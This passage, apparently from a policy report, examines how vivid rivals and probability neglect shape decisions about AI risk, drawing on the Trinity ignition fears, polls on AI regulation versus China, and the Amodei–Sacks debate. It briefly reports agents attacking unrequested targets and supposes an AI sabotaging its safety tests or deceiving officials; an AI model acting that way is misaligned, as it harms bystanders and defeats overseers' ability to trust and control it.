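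Rotblat accepted the dangers of the bomb because of the threat from Germany, and he stopped accepting them when that threat disappeared, as a sound comparison requires. His colleagues who stayed did not necessarily reason badly, because the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue. But their decision shows how a programme that began as a defence against one rival can outlast the threat from that rival. The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

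### Would the atmosphere burn?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work on the bomb, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory.

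Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in 1982, according to the magazine Nautilus. The reaction would die out if burning air lost energy faster than it produced it, and Bethe estimated that the bomb could not create the temperature or pressure necessary to prevent this. But according to Physics Today, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule ignition out completely. Teller had Emil Konopinski work on the problem at Los Alamos, and the two wrote a fuller classified report with Cloyd Marvin in 1946, the year after the test.

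The evidence is weaker for the limit of three in a million that Compton supposedly set for this danger. The figure comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe's recollections include no such limit, and he recalled never believing that the danger was real.

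If Compton did set the limit, it was a very cautious one. Suppose that giving up the bomb had an expected loss of 20, the same as refusing the AI's help in the base case. Three in a million is then the break-even probability only if the end of the world is a loss of about 6.7 million, or 67,000 times as bad as defeat. Compton may have thought the difference was about that large. He told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

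Probably no one could have known the chance so precisely. Such a calculation shows whether the air would burn if the physics is right, and most of the remaining danger is that someone has made a mistake. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and a 1% chance of ignition if there was one. The overall danger would have been ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. Weapons scientists did make serious errors. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, Los Alamos overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

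In Compton's account, a laboratory director chose the acceptable risk to all life on Earth, and no well-known account describes Roosevelt or his successor, Harry Truman, considering that risk. Hitler apparently did hear of a similar fear. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler was not pleased that the Earth might turn into a glowing star.

Political leaders did hear about a different danger, a nuclear arms race. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt and Winston Churchill about it and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. They refused, and Churchill suspected Bohr was a security risk. The arms race followed, and according to the Department of Energy (2010), nuclear weapons determined how the Cold War was fought. Bohr described a danger with no precedent and no enemy, so the failure of his warning fits the hypothesis about visible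 rivals. But Roosevelt and Churchill could also have understood him and decided that secrecy mattered more.

The comparison with AI is limited because physicists could check the danger of ignition with equations, and the bomb had no aims that might lead it to hide the answer. A government testing an AI it distrusts would have neither advantage.

### Cases chosen with hindsight

Historians usually study a decision because something dramatic followed. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15*, Yarhi-Milo herself raised doubts about a book on intelligence failures whose cases were wars that began with a successful surprise. Suppose leaders trust their personal impressions in 60 out of 100 confrontations, and this has no effect on the outcomes. If ten end in disaster, about six of those will involve a leader who trusted his impressions, as Chamberlain did. Someone who studied only the disasters could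 blame them on this habit, and would need the other 90 cases to see that it was about as common when disaster didn't follow.

Good outcomes can mislead just as easily. If the Trinity test had really had a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere, people would probably still have survived it, and most would now think the physicists were right to go ahead.

Evidence from before anyone knew the outcome is the best protection against hindsight bias. Chamberlain's letter about Hitler dates from September 1938, so it shows what he believed at the time, though not how often other leaders make the same mistake. Compton's figure of three in a million first appears 14 years after the test, when he already knew that it had not ignited the atmosphere.

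## How do the public and officials weigh competition with China against AI risk?

In current arguments about AI, the visible rival is usually China. Pollsters have asked Americans whether they would accept stricter AI rules if that meant falling behind China. Politicians and the heads of AI companies argue in public about how much the United States can risk slowing down.

### An early experiment

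GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, published an experiment on this in 2019. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of its report on American opinion, all respondents read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some were also given a short news article:

- The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and urged heavy US investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
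- The arms-race article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

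The nationalist article, which focused on the rival, did little to change either answer. Only the arms-race article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment. The chapter gives the reduction as 27% but doesn't state the unit, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It would be very large if the figure means 27 percentage points, but modest if it means 0.27 points on a rating scale.

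The effect may also be a fluke. The common-humanity article contained the same warning about war but changed little, and with three articles and two statements, the researchers had six chances to find an effect. The weak result for the nationalist article isn't conclusive either, because even the people who read no article had just read about an arms race with China.

On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Many people evidently didn't think the country had to choose between competing and cooperating.

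Respondents may also have overrated China's AI research. When GovAI asked how each country's AI research compared with that of other industrialised countries, 52% rated China's as above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of the United States. Different people rated each country, so nobody compared the two directly. Yet the United States was ahead on the measures the chapter cites. For example, 34% of those who presented papers at a leading AI conference in 2017 had an American affiliation and 23% a Chinese one. GovAI suggests that news stories about China catching up could explain the ratings.

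### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10, meaning "critical to U.S. national interest". Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, with 72% at 6 or more and 38% at 10.

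People who were more familiar with AI thought US leadership mattered more, but they were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's wider view of China, not from fears about AI. This pattern could arise because a familiar adversary shapes how people judge an unfamiliar technology, or because people have good reasons to distrust Chinese leadership in any field.

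Poll results change when people must choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. In a poll a year earlier, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally, though a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Republicans supported rules less than Democrats or independents did, but more Republicans wanted rules than opposed them. Swartz paraphrases the questions and gives no percentages for them, so these majorities could be narrow or large.

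A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, seems to show a similar result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition's members have an interest in that finding because AI threatens their jobs. The comparison is also weaker than a forced choice, since someone could agree with all of these statements and still care most about leading China.

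The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about policies for the most advanced AI. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The wording probably helped the standards option, which mentioned stopping AI from being used to make bioweapons or evade human control. The no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users and gave no equally frightening example, such as a Chinese cyberattack.

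The same poll comes closest to asking about misalignment. In it, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one combined a claim about the risk with a claim about Congress.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied independently and at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win (about 56%, against 44% for innovation). This effect was roughly four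 times that of either of the other features, and it was much the same for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace or policing.

Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The estimate for China also favored safety but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). People in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry could explain this difference, or people in powerful countries may see less need for help from others.

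Officials may care less about safety than the average survey respondent does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that "elite" respondents, meaning highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

| Survey | When | Sample | Sponsor | Did people have to choose between safety and staying ahead of China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
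| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | RAND, from its own income and philanthropic gifts | No, they rated US and Chinese leadership separately |
| Change Research, in Swartz | March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Change Research, a polling firm | Partly, since the cost of rules was global competitiveness |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 14,239 people in seven countries | University researchers | No, they chose between safety and innovation |
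| Human Artistry Campaign, in Jones | Published March 2026 | Americans, number not given | Human Artistry Campaign | No |
| Change Research, in Swartz | April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Change Research | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute | No, they chose between kinds of regulation |

### How people can want both

RAND's and Change Research's findings are compatible. RAND asked people to rate American leadership on its own, and people can call any number of goals critical when they don't have to choose between them. Change Research's April 2026 question used joint evaluation, in which people judge two options side by side, so it showed which of the two mattered more to them.

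A voter can also value the lead highly and think that stricter rules would do little to endanger it. Suppose that losing the lead to China would be a loss of 100 and an AI catastrophe a loss of 1,000. If stricter rules raise the chance of losing the lead by five percentage points and lower the chance of catastrophe by one point, they add 5 to the expected loss and subtract 10, so the voter should support them. If they instead raise the chance of losing the lead by 15 points, they add 15 and subtract 10, so the voter should oppose them. A question about "potentially" giving up the lead could describe either case.

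The polls count against a strong version of the hypothesis about visible rivals, in which the mere mention of China makes people disregard other dangers. Most voters polled in April 2026 did not choose the lead in AI.

But the question differed from the choice about a distrusted AI. Falling behind in AI might mean losing sales, which is much milder than losing a war, and "safety" may not have meant safety from misalignment. Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about AI's immediate harms than about extinction, and voters who want rules may likewise be thinking of jobs or children. A majority for stricter rules could therefore include many people who have never considered whether an AI system might turn against its users.

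### The argument against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China is close behind, that it won't slow down just because America does, and that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage. David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, has made the first two points. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Sacks said that President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that he warned that the American lead was only six to nine months and that overregulation could lose it. His figure is an estimate of the size of the lead, not of how likely America is to lose it or what would happen if it did.

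Trump made the third point in September 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). He also said the United States was "leading by a lot", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's warning.

Vice President JD Vance emphasised leadership in AI in a speech in Paris in February 2025. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He also said that the administration planned to keep America in the lead, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He gave specific examples of what rivals had done with AI. In Grabien's partial transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he says that hostile foreign adversaries have used it to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". Governments have already done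 these things, so he did not need to estimate their probability, but he also did not say how likely worse uses were.

By September 2026 Vance was acknowledging that AI carried risks as well as benefits, but he added, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He gave no probability for the risks.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts part of the argument about China but wants to go more slowly. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he gave no probability for this.

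In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He put no number on that danger. He objected to treating AI like a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He wrote that with the right choices, they could make that risk "very small".

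He is right that choices change the probability, but a government comparing two choices still needs to know the probability under each. "Very small" could describe a 0.1% chance of catastrophe or a 3% chance, and in the base case a group should accept the first risk and refuse the second.

### Replies to Amodei

Some critics think that Amodei's plan would not slow AI development enough to make it safe, or that China would not agree to it. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that this delay is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Writing for the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,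 Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing.

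Both men want to avoid losing to China. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A year or two is longer than the lead he describes, so his plan also depends on holding China back or getting it to slow down.

In his September essay, Amodei called for coordination with authoritarian governments and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, describes the hostile Chinese response. That response could be reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because a rival made it. It could also be a fair reading of a plan that would keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it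 permanently second, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a first step that Amodei welcomes in his November essay.

Other critics doubt that the danger from China is as large as Amodei suggests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear, for example, how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

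That last question affects the break-even calculation. People who believe that AI will decide everything should raise their estimate of the harm from a Chinese victory, and usually their estimate of the danger from a misaligned system too. Someone who raises only the first estimate will favour accepting the AI's help without good reason.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* questions whether China is in the same race. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies have invested far less in it than American companies have. If this is right, a sudden Chinese victory is less likely than many Americans assume. But China is less than a year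 behind and could change its plans quickly.

Most of the figures in this debate measure time, such as a lead of six to nine months, a delay of six weeks, or a postponement of two or three days. None of the statements above gives the probability that China would use a lead to defeat the United States, or that a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. Without those probabilities, nobody can turn a lead measured in months into an expected loss.

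### Explanations other than vividness

Officials who put China first may be responding to how easy it is to picture a hostile state, but there are other plausible reasons.

Commercial interest is one reason to emphasize competition with China. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports that technology companies have used the race with China to ask for contracts and resist regulation. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump that said "America Must Win the AI War". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California safety bill would let China take the lead. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer discloses that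 its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which works on catastrophic risks and so has its own view of the question.

Opponents suspect the safety side of similar motives. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to keep rivals out of the market, and Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks answered the September call for a slowdown by saying companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. That is a fair challenge to any one company, and Anthropic's six-week delay partly answers it. But a company that slows down alone may just lose its place to a less careful competitor, which is why Amodei wants the others to slow down too.

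Commercial interest and vividness can also work together. Companies choose the sales pitch that works, which would explain why officials hear so much about China. That pitch may work partly because officials can easily picture the threat. A researcher at the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

Strategic judgement is another possible explanation. Colin Kahl, a defence official under Biden, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated AI, the world might come to depend on models that carried the Chinese Communist Party's values. That concern is specific and reasonable, though Kahl gave no probability for it. Sacks's positions also look more like a strategy than a reaction to a frightening enemy. He defines winning as the world using American technology, and has argued that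 Chinese AI systems should run on American chips. Someone reacting to a vivid threat would be unlikely to want to sell it chips. In July 2026, Sacks also defended American companies that build on Chinese models.

Party loyalty seems to matter more for politicians than for voters. In September 2026 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for action to slow AI development, and Democrats attacked Trump's resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign. In the AI Policy Institute's poll three months earlier, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology did not affect people's preferences on regulation. Voters may have become more divided since Trump took a side, because people often adopt the views of politicians they support.

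Finally, some officials think the AI danger is very small. Trump called concern about it a "hoax", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). He also said that what people were warning about would not happen at all, according to *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That statement implies a probability of zero, and none of the other speakers came as close to giving a probability. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump's allies also dismiss the concerns as overblown or self-serving.

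If one official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, they should make opposite choices in the base case, even if they respond to vividness and probability in the same way. But the first official might have arrived at 0.1% because an AI catastrophe is hard to imagine, and no one can tell from public statements whether that happened.

Amodei and Sacks give similar estimates of how close China is, but Amodei wants a slower pace while Sacks warns against regulation. Their disagreement must come from something else, such as how dangerous they think AI is, how much regulation would cost, or what their interests are. A vivid picture of China could still influence them both.

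### The missing experiment

These surveys measured which policies people prefer. None varied the stated probability of either danger, as Sunstein did with arsenic in drinking water, so they can't show whether people neglect probability. A respondent who chose safety might have weighed the odds carefully or might have reacted to the thought of machines out of control. None included a question about whether people would accept help from a distrusted AI against an enemy, so applying the results to that choice is guesswork.

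An experiment could test directly for probability neglect. Participants would act as officials of a country with a 20% chance of losing a war to a hostile state. They could end that threat by accepting help from an AI system, but the system might cause a catastrophe ten times as bad as defeat. The experimenters would tell half the participants that the chance of catastrophe was 0.5%, and the other half that it was 5%. The break-even probability is 2%, so people who cared only about expected loss would accept at 0.5% and refuse at 5%. If 70% of the group told 0.5% accepted, and 65% of the group told 5% did too, most participants would seem to be paying little attention to the odds.

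The experimenters would also vary the description of the enemy. Some participants would read only that the state was hostile, while others would read about its leader, its past invasions and what its soldiers did to civilians. Both groups would be given the same probabilities, so if more people accepted the AI's help after reading the detailed description, its vividness would be affecting their decision.

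The experimenters would still need to ask participants how bad they thought each outcome was. Details of past atrocities might convince someone that defeat would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, and that person could consistently accept a 5% risk. They should also ask how likely participants thought each outcome was, because people don't always believe the figures they are given. A further group could read an equally detailed account of the AI sabotaging its own safety tests. If that reduced acceptance of the risk as much as the description of the enemy increased it, vividness would affect judgments of both dangers, and the direction of the bias would depend on which story officials had heard.

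## What helps people take probability into account?

Telling people the odds is often not enough. Sunstein cites a study in which people making imaginary business decisions rarely asked how likely each outcome was. People who have a figure may not understand it. In a survey by James Hammitt and John Graham, described in EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), 32% of Americans didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is a smaller risk than 1 in 10,000. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on health and safety risks.

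### Judging options side by side

One remedy is to evaluate options jointly. In an experiment described by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, people decided how much to pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. People who each saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades ($32,700, against $26,800), but those who saw both offered more to the one with more experience ($33,200, against $31,200).

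Hsee and colleagues explain that most people know what a grade of 4.9 means but can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot until they see a candidate with 10. Comparison gives more influence to features that are hard to judge alone, such as a small probability. An official who reads only that an AI carries a 5% risk may think the risk is small, but might react differently on seeing that AI beside a system with a 0.5% risk.

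Comparing options side by side may also weaken a strong feeling. In another experiment, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% found $500 each more acceptable than $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour. When they saw the two together, 75% preferred the unequal settlement, which gave them more money.

A government that hears about its rival and about AI misalignment at different times judges the two dangers separately. To compare them, it could put both probabilities and both losses on one page. The page would have to describe both dangers in similar detail, because a vivid description of one could make the other seem less serious. Students found a prize less attractive when it was presented beside a more vividly described cruise.

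People respond too little to probability even when they see risks side by side. Sunstein describes a study in which over 40% of people would pay the same to reduce risks of very different sizes. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

The evidence for joint evaluation is also mixed. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated related experiments that Hsee published in 1998, and again found that people who judged options separately sometimes valued the smaller one more. But the remedy depends on the less surprising half of the theory, that people prefer the larger option when they compare, and support for that half was weaker, according to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025).

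Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that comparing options can also lead people to choose poorly, because they will later experience only one of them. Officials comparing AI systems with risks of 0.5% and 0.7% might spend weeks on the difference, although both are well below the break-even probability of 2%.

### Pictures and comparisons

Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested whether pictures help. They interviewed 1,104 Americans by telephone about buying a side airbag, after mailing picture aids to most of them. Some people read that the airbag would cut their yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others read that it would cut it from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000. The first reduction is twice as large, so it should be worth about twice as much. The table gives the preliminary results, which EPA published.

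| Picture | Payment for the larger reduction, as a multiple of payment for the smaller |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 |

*Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) reported the final results. People paid more for the larger reduction with any of the three pictures, but their payments were proportional to the reduction only with the dots or the logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the risk by the same factor.

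Dots don't always work. Sund (2009), in *Sensitivity to scope in contingent valuation*, used them in a study of deaths from cardiac arrest outside hospital, and people were willing to pay less for the larger reduction in risk. Practice may help. *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* reports a survey of 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, that taught them to read coloured grids and tested their understanding before asking what they would pay. On average, people asked about a larger reduction would pay more. But everyone surveyed got the training, so the survey can't show how much it contributed.

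A chart that shows only probabilities could mislead a government weighing the threat from a rival against the danger from AI. On a sheet of 1,000 dots, a 20% chance of defeat would fill 200 dots, and a 5% chance of AI catastrophe would fill 50. The rival would look four times as bad, although the AI danger has the larger expected loss (50 against 20). To correct for this, each AI dot would need ten times the area of a rival dot, because the base case treats the catastrophe as ten times as bad as defeat.

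Comparisons with familiar risks also help. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with other risks such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell small probabilities apart, particularly scenarios at known points on the probability scale.

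Drawing the ace of spades from a full pack of cards, which has a 1.9% chance, is one such scenario for the break-even probability of 2%. Officials could ask whether an AI catastrophe seems more or less likely than that. A card draw is a better comparison than an earlier war or a film about robots because it isn't frightening.

These aids require a known probability. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that when the chance of a loss was ambiguous, making it 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on what people would pay for insurance. Their level of worry mattered much more than how likely they thought the loss was. Estimates of AI risk are also ambiguous, so a clear chart may help officials less than it helped people buying airbags.

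### When people are already angry

Sunstein relied on research by Peter Sandman and colleagues for the claim that outrage can matter as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. The same experiment tested whether better explanations help. In *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998), Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman sent 1,402 homeowners an invented news story about radiation in their homes and a test result for their own house.

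In the radon story the radiation was natural and the cancer risk was 40 in 1,000. In the nuclear-waste story someone had illegally used contaminated sand in the foundations, readers had reason to distrust the official in charge, and the risk was 1 in 100,000. A third story combined the same low risk with a natural source and nobody to blame.

Some homeowners received only the risk figure. Others received a comparison with normal background radiation instead. Still others received the figure with a chart that showed where their house stood among other radiation levels and causes of death. The table gives their average scores for perceived threat, on a scale from 4 to 23.

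| Story | Risk figure only | Comparison with normal radiation | Risk figure and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon, 40 in 1,000 | 13.88 | 16.45 | 15.76 |
| Nuclear waste, 1 in 100,000 | 12.57 | 10.94 | 10.45 |
| Natural radiation, 1 in 100,000 | 9.76 | Not tested | 7.63 |

When people saw only the risk figure, outrage added 2.8 points to perceived threat (the gap between the two low-risk stories), and the 4,000-fold difference in risk added 4.1 (the gap between the two natural sources). On a second scale, which measured willingness to pay for repairs or move house, each added 2.9 points. So the famous comparison is accurate for what people intended to do, but somewhat too strong for how threatened they felt.

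The chart made people respond more to the size of the risk. The gap due to risk doubled to 8.1 points, while the gap due to outrage stayed at 2.8. A good chart might therefore help officials see that a 5% AI risk is much worse than a 0.5% one, but it might not reduce the influence of their anger at a rival.

The comparison with normal radiation worked about as well as the chart, though it gave no probability of harm. This omission is a weakness because a level far above normal can still be harmless. Similarly, an AI company might reassure a government by saying that its system misbehaves less often than others, but the government would still need to know whether the remaining risk was above break-even.

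Homeowners who distrusted the official in the nuclear-waste story still trusted an independent university scientist who measured the radiation. Officials may likewise listen to an assessor who has no stake in selling the AI or in confronting the rival. But the homeowners spent only a few minutes reading about an invented problem, and Sandman and colleagues thought outrage might be more powerful in a real dispute lasting months.

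### Making a distant danger feel close

Charts suit people who are already thinking about a danger, but someone who has never taken it seriously may need to imagine it first. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. People describe their circumstances, and the system writes an opening based on them. It then suggests short continuations as they type, which they can accept or ignore.

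In the first experiment (1,007 people), some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the second (894 people), some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Others read an expert-written story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the As-If Machine changed people's answers than each alternative did.

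| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both stories made their dangers feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite story changed policy views substantially. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage, but they did not test this directly. The satellite story also involved a deliberate attack, while the funding story had no enemy, so the difference might be partly because people give extra weight to intended harm.

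Neither story was about AI misalignment. Opinions about misalignment are probably less settled than opinions about a hostile state, so a personal story might change them more, but it might also seem absurd. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". People would raise this objection to a story about an AI takeover at least as often.

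The system also worked on people with unfavourable views of AI. A story about life under a rival might therefore still move officials who distrust the AI that helped them write it. A government considering an AI's offer would be wise not to let that AI prepare the briefing.

### Should anyone make the AI danger vivid?

Sunstein advises governments that want the public to worry more about a real danger to stress the worst case instead of statistics. The As-If Machine offers some support for applying this advice to AI. It made people feel closer to the issue, and this effect was generally concentrated among those who had felt least connected to it, so fewer were left thinking that the issue had little to do with them. Officials who have never considered an AI catastrophe may need something similar before they will look at an estimate of its probability.

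The objection to frightening stories is that they work whether the danger is large or small. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make even an invented risk feel personal. Suppose that officials round the chance of an AI catastrophe down to zero, then read a story so alarming that they refuse the AI's help at any level of risk. They are right to refuse if the true chance is 5%, but they should have accepted the help if it is 0.1%.

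A vivid warning can correct a bias or create one, depending on how likely the danger is, and people disagree about that. Someone who puts the chance at 5% will see the warning as a correction, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will see it as manipulation, even if they agree about the psychology. Adding reassuring numbers afterward may not undo the warning's effect. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing an unlikely danger made people more concerned, even when most of the discussion was credible reassurance.

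A government could try to assess the danger from a rival and the danger from AI misalignment in the same way. It could commission accounts of the same length and quality, give both probabilities over the same period and with the same denominator, and ask for the same standard of evidence. For example, officials who want proof that an AI could deceive them should also want more than a guess about the rival's intentions.

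Equal stories about the two risks could still have unequal effects, because detail can make any event seem more likely and opinions may change more easily on an unfamiliar topic. A government could test for this by giving some advisers only the figures and others the figures with both stories. If the two groups chose differently, the government could check whether the stories contained relevant information, such as a harm the figures had left out. If they didn't, it would have reason to rely on the group that saw only the figures.

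### Forecasts and their limits

Better presentation can't help if the estimate is wrong, but training does improve some forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments on world politics that began in 2011, less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by roughly 6 to 11%. Those forecasters could usually find out within months whether they had been right, but nobody can get that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

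Long-range forecasts of AI risk differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The 2% break-even probability falls between these figures, and the two groups' estimates hardly converged after months of discussion.

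The superforecasters' record doesn't show that they are right. Both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it the lower chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts were also made before most of the recent progress in AI. The more recent model by Roussel and colleagues uses 15%.

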